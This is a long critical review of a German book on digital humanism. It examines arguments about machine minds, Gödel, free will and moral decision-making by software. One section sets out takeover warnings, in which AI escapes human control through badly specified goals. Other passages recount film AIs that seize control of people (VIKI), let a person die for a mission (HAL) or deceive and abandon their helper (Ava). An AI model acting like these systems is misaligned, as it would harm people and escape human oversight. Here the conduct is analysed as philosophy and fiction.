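# Was kann und darf Künstliche Intelligenz? (2023) by Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld

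## The 2018 book behind the 2023 edition

*Was kann und darf Künstliche Intelligenz?* ("What can and may artificial intelligence do?") is a German paperback by the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld. The Munich publisher Piper published it in autumn 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The subtitle translates as "A plea for digital humanism: ChatGPT, metaverse and the consequences".

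The library catalogue lists the paperback as an updated and expanded edition, without the title of the earlier book. That book is almost certainly *Digitaler Humanismus* ("Digital Humanism"), which Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld published with Piper in 2018. This is an inference from the matching authors, publisher and key term in the subtitle. The 2018 argument is the best guide to where the 2023 edition started, but the update may have dropped or rewritten any part of it.

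### The authors and their method

Nida-Rümelin studied philosophy and physics and taught philosophy and political theory at the University of Munich. He was state minister for culture and media in the German federal government in 2001 and 2002, and by 2022 he was vice president of the German Ethics Council, a national advisory body. He had used the phrase "digital humanism" in talks for many years before the book. Weidenfeld, his wife, has a doctorate in American studies from Berlin, teaches film studies and creative writing, and has written novels and non-fiction.

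The German original, *Digitaler Humanismus*, has a foreword by each author, twenty numbered chapters and a short conclusion. Most chapters take their title from a line of film dialogue. The chapter on economic rationality is called "Crew expendable", from Ridley Scott's *Alien*, and the chapter on moral dilemmas is called "Save Calvin!", from *I, Robot*. A few titles come from other sources, including a begging e-mail that Weidenfeld received from a stranger and a non sequitur from a chatbot she was questioning ("I own a Tiguan. Her name is Akira").

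The book won the Bruno Kreisky prize as the best political book of 2018. An Italian translation followed in 2019 and an open-access English one, *Digital Humanism*, in 2022. For the English edition, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld dropped the film quotations from the chapter titles, wrote a new preface and added some references to recent work. The English text therefore also differs from the 2018 book, but it is close enough to serve as the source for the 2018 argument.

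A typical chapter opens with a film scene, draws a philosophical question from it, argues for an answer and then returns to the film. The chapter on emotions begins with *Ex Machina*, in which a young programmer has to judge whether a robot called Ava has a mind. Ava's face shows surprise, hurt and finally love. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld ask whether such behaviour could ever amount to having the feeling, discuss philosophers who have written on that question, and then return to what Ava does with the programmer's trust.

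This makes the book accessible, but the authors do not read all the films in the same way. They take *The Matrix*, where humans rebel against machines that keep them in a simulation, more or less at face value, as a celebration of the human spirit. Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* and Scott's *Blade Runner* invite compassion for artificial beings that suffer, but the authors do not accept this appeal. They read Spielberg's robots as a metaphor for the enslavement of African Americans and Scott's dying android as a metaphor for the human power to change. Both readings are defensible as film criticism, but neither is evidence about machines, so the book's case has to rest on the arguments it makes between the film scenes.

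### The terms

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld use several key words in ways that a reader could easily misunderstand. They use "AI" very broadly, for everything from pocket calculators to self-learning software. They also capitalise "Artificial Intelligence" on purpose, because, as they explain in a footnote, writing it in lower case would already concede that such a thing exists.

Strong AI is the thesis that software systems are conscious, make decisions and pursue goals, rather than merely simulating these things. On this view, a phone's voice assistant that sounds disappointed may well be disappointed. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld hold that the software produces the signs of disappointment but does not feel it. In their afterword they distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the materialist version, the human brain is a complicated computer, and talk of beliefs and feelings will die out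 as science advances. In the animistic version, which they find in many Hollywood films, software has a mind like ours.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld use **animism** to mean treating lifeless things as if they had minds. Someone who resents a computer for disobeying is momentarily an animist. They borrow the diagnosis from Sigmund Freud, who in 1913 connected the belief in ensouled objects with childish fantasies of omnipotence. **Mechanism** is the reverse mistake of seeing a person as a machine. Their example is a brain scan of someone deciding to drink a cup of coffee. A researcher who concludes from the image that the brain, and not the person, made the decision has in their view moved from a correlation to an ideology.

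The term **weak AI** needs the most care, because most people now use it for AI built for a narrow task, such as a chess program or a spam filter. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld use it for the thesis that computers can in principle simulate all human thinking and deciding, with no claim that they are conscious. An example would be a program with no inner life that reached the same verdicts as a good judge and gave the same reasons. The authors reject this thesis without denying that chess programs work.

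Their description of weak AI also narrows slightly, from perception, feeling and thought in the fifth chapter to cognitive capacities alone in the afterword. The narrower version suits their argument better, because their main objection to weak AI comes from mathematical logic, which has more to do with reasoning than with feeling. In a later essay, *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin describes the critique of strong and weak AI as the central argument of the position.

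Deliberation is the weighing of reasons while the outcome is still open. A father has promised to take one daughter to the cinema, and on the way he hears that his other daughter has a high fever. He considers both obligations and decides that the doctor comes first. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld consider it essential that nothing had settled the result before he began to weigh them. They believe this ability makes people free and responsible, and separates them from animals and machines.

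**Authorship** results from deliberation over a lifetime, as a person shapes her life and actions by her own reasons and takes responsibility for them. It requires more than skill in getting what she happens to want, because she must also choose her goals. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld give the counterexample of an opportunist who adjusts her wishes to whatever meets the least resistance and so loses the authorship of her life, even if she gets everything she wants.

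**Digital humanism** is the position that digital technology should strengthen human reason, self-determination and responsibility, and that machines are not persons. In politics, this means supporting digital tools that help more citizens inform themselves and join the debate, and opposing the replacement of parliament's decisions with mass online votes. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe their attitude to technology as instrumental. They ask what a tool is good for and where it could do harm, and they say explicitly that they do not want to slow progress.

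### Silicon Valley ideology and transhumanism

Throughout the book, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue against what they call "Silicon Valley ideology", a label they admit is somewhat simplistic. They trace it to the American Puritans' hope of building a world of the pure and righteous who have left sin behind. In the digital version, software engineers replace God as creators. They create an AI that improves itself and makes no errors, and they expect a paradise in which everything is transparent, connected and unambiguous. The Berlin-Brandenburgische Akademie der Wissenschaften (2018) wrote in *Digitaler Humanismus*, its invitation to the book launch that November, that AI was threatening to become a substitute religion for this ideology.

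Another, older root is rationalism. The Pythagoreans of the fifth century BC believed that number orders the world, and the Stoics added that strict laws govern everything and that human reason shares in the reason of the world. In the seventeenth century Leibniz imagined a universal calculating machine. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld offer what they call a bold conjecture, that AI has revived this rationalism by promising the one thing Leibniz and his contemporaries lacked, the means to collect and process all the data. They suspect that behind it lies an unconscious wish to make up for how chaotic life is, but they leave that question to psychoanalysts.

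In their account, the ideology is dangerous because it starts from something good. Its followers want to improve human life, as humanists do, but they come to regard the limits of human nature as defects and eventually look forward to leaving the human being behind. By then humanism has turned into transhumanism, the movement to take people beyond the human condition through technology.

The transhumanism chapter is fairer to the movement than this summary suggests. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld point out that glasses, hearing aids and artificial legs already extend the body, and they ask whether people will grow used to implanted chips in the same way. They describe trials in which a scanner picked up a person's imagined movements and a robot carried them out, and call the benefit to paralysed people undeniable. Their worries are mostly practical. Somebody could use such a link to make people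 do things, impulse control might work less well through it, and a soldier who identifies with a powerful robot body might become cruel. In *RoboCop*, the film that frames the chapter, a company secretly controls the software inside an injured policeman, who still believes his decisions are his own.

They use a different argument against the wish to live forever. The American foundation Alcor offers to preserve people's brains after death, in the hope of reviving them later in a cloned or mechanical body. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call this wish regressive and narcissistic, since accepting one's mortality is part of being an adult. This is a weak argument, because a childish wish can still come true and be worth having. They half concede this a page later, when they observe that the equally old fantasy of flying became an ordinary industry.

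Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld finally distinguish humanists, who improve life within the limits of the human condition, from transhumanists, who question those limits. They appeal to Aristotle's advice to keep to the middle between extremes. This advice offers a general guide, but a hospital could not use it to decide which implant goes too far.

It is also somewhat unclear who holds the ideology. In the introduction, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld set it out without quoting any text or naming any engineer, investor or company that subscribes to it. In the afterword, they attribute the message of salvation to "many entrepreneurs from Silicon Valley", again without names. Elsewhere they mention real projects, such as Elon Musk's brain-chip company Neuralink. But their central charge is that people went from wanting better tools to wanting humanity replaced, and they give no example of anyone who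 did.

### Doom, euphoria and the warnings of a takeover

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld place themselves between the apocalyptics and the euphorics. They disagree with the apocalyptics because they trust human reason, and with the euphorics because they see systematic limits to what digital technology can do. The book focuses mainly on the euphorics.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld give the apocalyptic camp about a paragraph, in the introduction. They name the roboticist Daniel H. Wilson, who wrote the thriller *Robopocalypse*; the physicist Stephen Hawking; and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known book-length case that advanced AI could escape human control. They say all three warn that robots will one day surpass humans and turn against them. A footnote adds Hawking's remark that the future is a race between the power of technology and the wisdom of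 its users, and another mentions the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who fears an arms race ending in software that spreads like a virus.

By this point the book has already discussed many stories about artificial beings, including Prometheus, the Golem, Frankenstein's creature, and the rebellious workers of Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld remark that such myths take on new technological forms but stay the same at the core, although they grant that real technical possibilities have now given them new life. Directly after the warnings, they turn to strong AI and predict that people will one day regard it as a modern form of animism.

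Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld classify the warnings but do not argue against them, and they do not mention Hawking or Bostrom again in the main text. The closest they come to a reply is in discussing the film *Ex Machina*, where Ava's inventor predicts that AIs will one day look back on humans as humans look at fossil skeletons. They treat this prediction as a masochistic fantasy about the extinction of Western civilisation.

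The case against strong AI does not fill this gap. Bostrom's argument requires only a system that is much better than people at reaching goals, and a goal that somebody has specified badly. The machine need not be conscious or hate anyone. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accept a small version of this danger. They say that HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, does not think at all and only carries out its programme of completing the mission. HAL leaves an astronaut to die for the sake of that programme, and they conclude that giving software power over life and death would unleash hell on earth.

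Their disagreement with Bostrom must then be about whether software could outperform people in every area. Only their argument against weak AI bears on this, and they do not apply it to him. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that no machine can copy human judgment completely, and a system that fell well short of that could still be dangerous.

The dismissal is also less final than it sounds. In the twentieth chapter, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld consider emergentism, the view that higher levels of nature, such as life or mind, have properties that the levels below do not determine. They write that anyone who holds this view cannot rule out that software systems will one day have mental states. They also know of no argument in principle that only biological matter can produce feelings or intentions. They limit their verdict that machines have no minds to "the current state of digital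 technologies".

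## The 2018 argument that AI cannot think, feel or decide

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld are sure that existing software does not think, feel or decide, though they leave open whether some future machine could have a mind. They also argue that no program will ever reproduce all of human reasoning. These two claims need different arguments, because a program that imitated a person perfectly would prove weak AI true but might still have no inner life, in which case strong AI would be false. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin describes the difference between strong and weak AI as one between identification and simulation.

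### Simulated feeling

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld begin their case against strong AI with feelings. They see no reason beyond the outward signs to credit software with feelings, so they take the signs to be simulated. In *Ex Machina*, Ava's inventor secretly taps the world's phone cameras and microphones, and Ava learns from the recordings which expression suits which moment. This explains her skill without assuming that she feels anything.

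Inferring feelings from outward signs would be legitimate if behaviourism were true. On this view, "Jacob is in pain" means only that Jacob behaves in a certain way, for example by crying out or pulling his hand off the stove. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld object that someone can be in pain without showing it, like a patient who keeps still at the dentist's or an imaginary "super-Spartan" who never flinches.

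These examples count against behaviourism but not against functionalism, a more serious rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, functionalists define a mental state by the causal role it plays, just as a doorstop is whatever holds a door open, no matter what it is made of. The Spartan's pain still has such a role, because it makes him want relief and he has to make an effort to hide it. A functionalist can therefore agree that he is in pain, and can say the same of a machine with the right inner organisation.

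Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also use the argument from qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that someone could study a bat's brain completely and still not know what it is like to be a bat. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees a blue sky, she learns something new. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld conclude that feelings are not identical with physical states, whether in a brain or in a computer.

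But if the argument works, it applies equally to brains and chips. Nobody can find the bat's experience by examining its brain, yet the bat has experiences. So an engineer who finds no feeling in a chip has not shown that there is none.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld therefore need another way to separate people from machines, and they rely mainly on resemblance. They say that children perceive other minds before they can speak, and that our whole picture of the world would collapse if we doubted this perception. In their view, other people and the higher mammals are enough like us for us to trust that they have minds, but computers are not. This is a reasonable ground for doubting that today's machines have minds, but resemblance comes in degrees.

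Turing (1950) had already considered a similar objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Professor Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the problem by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He proposed questioning the machine about its sonnet, as an examiner questions a student who may have learned the answers by heart. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld extend the convention to people but not to machines, however well the machines answer.

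They read the film's ending less carefully. Ava leaves Caleb, the programmer who helped her escape, locked in a room to die, and they take her indifference as proof that she has no consciousness. A human who did this would be monstrous, but nobody would conclude that he lacked consciousness.

### Animism as a diagnosis

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also try to explain why people believe in machine minds. Their example is Sebastian, a lonely genetic designer in *Blade Runner* who builds mechanical dolls and calls them his friends. They see in such beliefs the fantasies of omnipotence that Freud described, a refusal to grow up, and even a narcissistic disorder.

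Even if Freud's explanation is true of Sebastian, it has no bearing on whether a machine can think, since people sometimes hold true beliefs for childish reasons. The same applies to Turing's explanation of the opposite view. He thought that many people deny that machines can think because they like to believe that humans are superior, and he recommended consoling them instead of refuting them.

The charge of animism also fits badly with the argument from resemblance, in which a small child's readiness to perceive minds is the foundation of human knowledge. In the Freudian passage, seeing minds in things is a childish error. Both claims can be right, but only if there is some way to tell correct perceptions of minds from mistaken ones, and the word "animism" does not provide one. The belief that computers have minds counts as animism only after someone has shown that they have none.

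In his later article *What is digital humanism*, Nida-Rümelin connects animism with mechanism. People who credit a machine with understanding may come to see themselves as machines too, and then they lose their belief in open-ended deliberation and personal responsibility. This is plausible as a warning about a habit of mind, but it does not follow logically, because someone could believe that a machine had acquired real freedom without believing any less in human freedom.

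### The Chinese room

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld use the Chinese room thought experiment, published by the American philosopher John Searle in 1980, in their argument about understanding. A woman who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room. Someone slips a written question in Chinese through the door, for example about the colour of snow. She uses a manual in her own language to find which shapes to copy out in reply. A Chinese speaker outside reads the answer, "white", and concludes that someone in the room knows Chinese.

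On this argument, a computer, like the woman, follows rules for handling symbols by their shapes. If this gives her no understanding of Chinese, it gives the computer none either. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that a real speaker, by contrast, uses the word for snow to refer to snow, says things for a purpose, and forms expectations from what she hears.

The best-known objection is the "systems reply". In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Chinese Room Argument*, the woman does not understand Chinese, but she is only one part of a system that does. Searle answered that she could memorise the manual and do all the work in her head. She would then contain the whole system and still not know what the symbols meant.

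Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject the conclusion of the systems reply without discussing the reply itself. They say that the whole room, even if it is functionally equivalent to someone who understands Chinese, fails to understand it because the room has no intentions or expectations. But a functionalist would say that a room with the right organisation does have them, so they assume what they need to prove.

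Other thought experiments support opposite conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and that none of them understood English. The neurons would doubt that together they produced an English speaker, and they would be wrong. Ned Block imagined the people of China phoning one another in the same pattern as neurons activate one another in a brain in pain. Few people would believe that the nation was in pain. Searle's example shows that correct answers do not prove understanding, but it is much less clear that it rules out understanding in every possible program.

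Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also argue that a chess computer examines an enormous number of positions, whereas a human player considers a few promising moves. If both thought in the same way, the human would have no chance. This is evidence that the computer does not think about chess as a person does, and a functionalist should accept that, because the inner workings differ. But it does not show that a machine with different inner workings could not think.

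Searle later went further and reached a conclusion that Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call "radical, simple, and true". He argued that a computer handles symbols only in the interpretation of the people who use it. For example, a circuit that puts out a high voltage only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if engineers read a high voltage as 1, but "or" if they read it as 0, so its physics alone does not determine which operation it computes.

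This argument creates a problem for the rest of the book. In the same chapter, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that a central difference between robots and humans is that robots follow algorithms and humans do not. But if algorithms exist only from the users' point of view, a computer by itself does not follow one either. They could say instead that an algorithm correctly predicts what a computer will do and that no algorithm could do this for a person, but this would need a separate argument.

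Their remark that physics can describe a computer completely raises a similar difficulty. They also say that intentions and reasons cannot be objects of physics, yet people, who have physical bodies, have both. In the twentieth chapter, they answer that mechanical processes do not determine human beings, and that people change their own mental states by weighing reasons and, through these states, change the physical world. The case against machine minds therefore depends on a claim about human freedom.

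### Determinism and open deliberation

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld use a scene from *The Matrix* to argue for this freedom. A fortune teller called the Oracle tells the hero, Neo, not to worry about the vase. He turns to look for it and knocks it over. They argue that nobody could foresee human actions in this way, an argument they take from the philosopher Karl Popper.

If laws fixed everything people do, a perfect fortune teller could predict it. People's actions depend on their beliefs, so she would also have to predict those beliefs, including every future discovery. But anyone who can predict a discovery has already made it, so it is no longer a future discovery. Since there are new discoveries, laws cannot fix everything people do.

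The argument is weakest where it infers that whatever is fixed can be predicted. The trillionth decimal digit of pi was fixed in 1900, but nobody then could have known it, and calculating it later added to knowledge. A world could follow strict laws even if nobody in it could calculate what came next. Turing similarly said that computers often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out beforehand what they would do.

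Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld do not think chance would enable a machine to decide. Many programs choose among next steps at random, with set probabilities. Such a program may be unpredictable, but it has not weighed any reasons. This is correct, and it also applies to people, since a random event in the brain would not make anyone free.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld acknowledge that most philosophers today are compatibilists, who hold that a person can be free even if laws determine everything she does, provided she can do what she wishes. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reply that such freedom falls short of authorship and of deliberation with an open outcome. They appeal mainly to how people see themselves, and they warn that praise, blame and responsibility would lose their basis without this stronger freedom. The warning shows how much is at stake, but people could be mistaken about themselves.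 A compatibilist can also accept much of this picture, since she can agree that weighing reasons produces the decision even if earlier causes determined how the weighing would go.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that there would be no free agents if anyone could predict actions, or even how probable each action was, before the deliberation. Their own example of the father suggests that this condition is too strict. Any friend could have predicted that he would take his feverish daughter to the doctor and skip the cinema, and nobody would call him unfree for that reason.

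The result matters for machines because a computer's next step is either determined or random. If deliberation must be neither, no digital computer deliberates, even if its output is well argued. But if the compatibilists are right, a machine that compared reasons and acted on the comparison might be making a decision.

### Gödel and the case against weak AI

None of this refutes weak AI, which concerns only what computers can simulate. In the Chinese room thought experiment, the simulation even succeeds. To refute weak AI, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld need to show that the simulation must fail somewhere, and they try to do so with a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

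Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld first argue that learning systems follow algorithms, as all computers do. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against itself many times. Its programmers had not written its strategy, but an algorithm still governed how it learned and what counted as success. They are right about this, because a neural network on an ordinary computer is still a program that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could run.

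Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. If such a system is free of contradictions and rich enough for arithmetic, there are true statements of arithmetic that it cannot prove. In his lecture *Theoretische Informatik und Logik*, the computer scientist Markus Krötzsch (2026) gives the example of a machine that writes out, one after another, every possible proof from the standard axioms of modern mathematics, and stops only if it proves that 0 = 1. The machine will run for ever if the axioms are free of contradictions, as they presumably are, but nobody can prove from those axioms that it will. A Turing machine with only 1,919 internal states can carry out the search.

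Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld conclude from Gödel's theorem that no algorithm could represent human thought as a whole. This conclusion needs the further premise that human thought has no similar limit. They hardly argue for that premise, but both the book and the essay refer to people who have. The philosopher John Lucas defended it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose in two later books.

*Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, on the website Reducing Suffering, quotes a summary of Penrose's version. Suppose that some formal system captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so the system must be sound too. I can then see that a certain statement about the system is true, although Gödel's theorem shows that the system cannot prove it. My reasoning therefore goes beyond the system, so no formal system can capture all of it.

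The doubtful step in Penrose's argument is "I know that my reasoning is sound". People contradict themselves and make mistakes, and Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld themselves insist that humanists are fallibilists, who accept that any of their beliefs could turn out to be false. A fallibilist can hope that her reasoning contains no contradiction, but she cannot claim the certainty that the argument requires.

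Barcsák (2025), in *The Ethics of Logic*, treats the premise as a commitment to the consistency of human reasoning, which he says the argument needs. He calls this commitment ethical and unavoidable for anyone who uses formal logic to gain knowledge. He may be right, but people can be committed to consistency and still reason inconsistently.

Turing had given the basic reply in 1950. He agreed that every machine has questions it cannot answer correctly, but said that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. A person who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, and another might answer it correctly. People have similar limits. Consider the sentence "Anna will never assert this sentence". It is false if she ever asserts it and true if she never does, so only other people can assert it truthfully.

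Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld do not answer this reply. They cite Turing's 1938 doctoral thesis, in which he accepted that Gödel's theorem had shown that no system of formal logic can do without intuition. They also quote his later remark that people develop their intellect only among other people, and add that no algorithm can capture this shared practice of reasoning, which Turing's remark does not imply. According to the philosopher Panu Raatikainen, many logicians and philosophers, starting with Gödel and Turing themselves, have found such direct arguments from Gödel's theorem against mechanism flawed. The afterword therefore considerably overstates the case by calling these results a "conclusive refutation" of weak AI. In his essay, Nida-Rümelin is a little more careful, saying that one can interpret the theorem as proof that the mind does not work like an algorithm.

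Both texts also misdescribe what computers can do with proofs. The essay states that algorithms cannot write proofs even in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", and gives Gödel's theorem as the reason. The relevant result, which Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936, is that no algorithm can correctly decide for every formula of this logic whether it is valid. But if a formula is valid, a machine that lists all proofs, like the one in Krötzsch's example, will eventually find a proof of it.

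A footnote in the book goes further and says that for many easily provable theorems no Turing machine could produce the proof step by step. This is false, because a Turing machine can list every proof in a formal system and will eventually reach any given one, although the search could take longer than the age of the universe.

### Proofs and discoveries by AI

AI systems have since become fast enough for this to matter. In 2026 they solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and proof-checking software verified some of the proofs. Programs can evidently write difficult proofs without trying every possibility.

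These proofs count most heavily against Nida-Rümelin's other argument against weak AI in the essay. If people worked as deterministically as Turing machines, he writes, genuine innovation would be unimaginable. He finds it more plausible that weak AI is false than that innovation does not exist. But programs running on digital computers have now found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, and such proofs are innovations by any ordinary standard. Nida-Rümelin could object that the programs learned from human mathematics, but human mathematicians learn from it too, and Turing had already asked who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching.

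The proofs do not establish weak AI. That thesis covers all human thinking and deciding, and a program that succeeds in mathematics may still be unable to match a good judge or parent. Gödel's limits also continue to apply to every program that derives its theorems from a fixed set of axioms.

They also don't settle questions about consciousness or understanding. Given enough time and a good enough manual, the woman in the Chinese room could write out the same proofs without knowing what they were about. A functionalist may see the performance as evidence of understanding, while a follower of Searle will see a better simulation. In *AI*, a handbook chapter focused on large language models, Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026) argue that definitions of AI likewise differ more because of philosophical assumptions than because of disagreement over evidence. They cautiously propose defining AI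 as the simulation of behaviour that people usually associate with human intelligence.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld could give up the argument from Gödel without losing much. They think they need it because they do not see how anyone could still say what distinguishes people from machines if computers could simulate every human ability. But their chapter on feelings already contains an answer, which is that even a perfect simulation of a feeling is not a feeling.

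## The 2018 argument about what AI may be used for

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also reject the argument that, even if software does not deliberate, it should make moral decisions because it gets better results than people do. They expect software to decide by optimising, which they think is the wrong way to make moral decisions. This objection has little to do with consciousness.

### Optimisation and non-comparability

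Engineers must give an optimising program a value function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an estimate of how likely each outcome is after each available action. For each action, the program multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected value. It then picks the action with the highest expected value. If the numbers stand for human welfare, the program follows utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of welfare.

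The villain of the film *I, Robot* is such a program. VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer, confines people to their homes and has its robots shoot those who fight back. It reasons that humanity will otherwise destroy itself through war and pollution. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accept that this is sound utilitarian reasoning and treat it as an objection to utilitarianism. A utilitarian could answer that a world under house arrest would be miserable, so VIKI fails by its own standard. But the book extends the objection to every theory that judges actions only by their consequences, whether for welfare, profit or the preservation of nature.

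Their alternative is the principle of non-comparability, under which nobody may offset one person's life or rights against another's. Doctors must do everything to save an injured motorcyclist, even if his death would free organs that could save several patients. A judge may not convict a man she believes innocent, however many crimes the verdict would deter. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld take the underlying idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who complained that utilitarianism ignores the "separateness of persons". Someone who studies while working accepts two hard years for a better life later, so the hardship and the benefit are both hers. If doctors let the motorcyclist die for his organs, he would lose his life and other people would benefit. People may still give things up for others if they choose to.

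This is a good argument against utilitarian software, but not against software in general. A programmer can make the program first discard every option that sacrifices someone and then look for the best of the rest. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld do not consider this design, and write as if every optimising program must trade lives and rights against each other.

### The rescue in *I, Robot*

They apply the principle to an accident in the same film. Detective Spooner and a girl called Sarah are in separate cars sinking in a river. A robot reaches Spooner, who shouts at it to save her instead. It pulls him out and she drowns. Spooner later explains that the robot had calculated a 45% chance of survival for him and 11% for Sarah.

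If the robot counts only lives, it goes to Spooner, because it has a 45% chance of saving him and an 11% chance of saving Sarah. In a hundred such accidents, this rule would save about 45 people, while always going to the child would save about 11. A designer could give children's lives extra weight, but Sarah's would have to count more than four times as much as Spooner's for the robot to choose her.

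Spooner thinks the robot made the wrong choice: "11% is more than enough. A human being would have known that." Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld side with him, saying that people in emergencies follow moral intuition and do not optimise. Spooner might be satisfied if the program gave extra weight to children, but Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would still object because it would still express the value of one life in terms of another.

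If nobody may compare the two lives, we cannot conclude that the robot should have saved Sarah, since that would put her life first. The case also differs from the motorcyclist's, because the robot did not use Sarah's death to save Spooner. It could help only one of them, and a ban on sacrificing people does not settle whom a rescuer should help.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld could have made a better objection. Spooner had asked the robot to save Sarah and was willing to die for her. They say elsewhere that a request is in itself a reason to act, and that people may give up their own advantage for others. On those grounds, the robot wronged Spooner by ignoring his request, whatever the percentages were.

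The robot would still have had to choose if it had refused to calculate. If it went to the nearer car, who lived would depend on distance, and if it did nothing, both people would die. Tossing a coin would give each of them the same chance of being picked, but it would save only about 28 people in a hundred such accidents, 17 fewer than the maximising rule. Someone could reasonably accept that loss for the sake of fairness. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld cannot easily do so, because they say that a real moral dilemma is too serious to be settled by dice. They openly accept that, under their principle, people will sometimes incur guilt whatever they do. They don't say what a machine should do when no human is there to choose.

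### Moral judgment and dilemmas

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also doubt that any formula could capture morality. They list several kinds of moral reason: requests, commitments, the duties of a role such as parent or teacher, and equal respect for everyone. These can conflict, as when a school catches fire and a teacher has to get her class out while her own child is in the next room. They think neither utilitarianism nor Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles one could want everybody to follow, can settle such cases. They add that weighing these reasons takes empathy, which a computer without feelings could at best simulate.

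But software does not have to apply a formula. Engineers also train it to imitate human judgments. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld know this, and they reply that humans choose the training examples and decide which answers are correct. This is a good reason to deny that the software is a moral agent, but it does not show that the software would judge badly.

They think the limits of software are clearest in moral dilemmas, where someone can meet only one of two obligations and remains guilty of failing the other. In one of their examples, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a tourist in South America named Jim comes upon twenty captives about to be shot. The officer in charge offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one. For a utilitarian, one death is better than twenty, and Jim would have nothing to regret. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld believe Jim will be guilty either way, though they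 note Williams's point that the officer would still be the one responsible for the situation.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld conclude that computers cannot be a model of practical reason, because computers deliver unambiguous results. But Jim's decision is also unambiguous, since he either shoots or refuses. It is a dilemma because either way he fails to meet an obligation and feels guilty about it. A program could record the unmet obligation, although on their view it could not feel guilty. That inability is a reason to want a person to answer for the decision, but it isn't evidence that a program would choose worse.

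### Self-driving cars

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld point out that legislators, manufacturers and programmers decide how a self-driving car will behave long before a crash, so nobody decides anything in the moment. They want these people to rule out any comparison of lives, including one life against seventeen injuries, or a young victim against an old one with fewer years to live.

They give two further arguments against programming cars simply to minimise injuries. First, suppose six people step into the road without looking, and the car can avoid them only by seriously injuring its passenger or someone on the pavement. A minimising program might injure the one innocent person to protect the six who caused the danger. Second, if cars about to crash steered towards the best-protected vehicle nearby, because its occupants were most likely to survive, buyers would have a reason to choose less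 safe cars. The first argument is about fairness, but a utilitarian could accept the second, which is about consequences, and use it to design a better program.

A car that may not compare lives still needs a rule for emergencies, and the simplest would be to brake hard and stay in lane. But the car would then hit whoever is in the lane, and its manufacturer knows this in advance. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld could reply that such a rule does not choose a victim by treating one life as worth less than another. This difference matters morally, although the rule may lead to more deaths.

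Their principle is also less decisive here than in the hospital. In a town where everyone walks and drives equally often, and nobody knows who will be in the next accident, a minimising rule would lower each resident's risk of death. Each could therefore accept it for her own sake, much as the student accepts two hard years. Real towns are less equal, since some people never own a car but still have to cross the road.

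Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld do not demand a ban on fully autonomous driving, but they would allow it only if it violated no fundamental principle of humanity. They believe that assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible, can deliver all the safety benefits. They also expect children, cyclists and lost tourists to keep sharing city streets for decades. If society does change the whole transport system, they would rather it adopt publicly run modules that link up in traffic than private cars that drive home empty.

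### Schools, parliaments and jobs

In the chapters on education, democracy and work, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld mostly set out general aims. Schools should strengthen judgment and personality, because pupils who can look up anything still have to decide what to believe. Schools should also maintain a common body of knowledge, because without one people cannot even discuss their disagreements. The most specific advice is that schools should not teach pupils to use particular digital products, since such skills soon go out of date.

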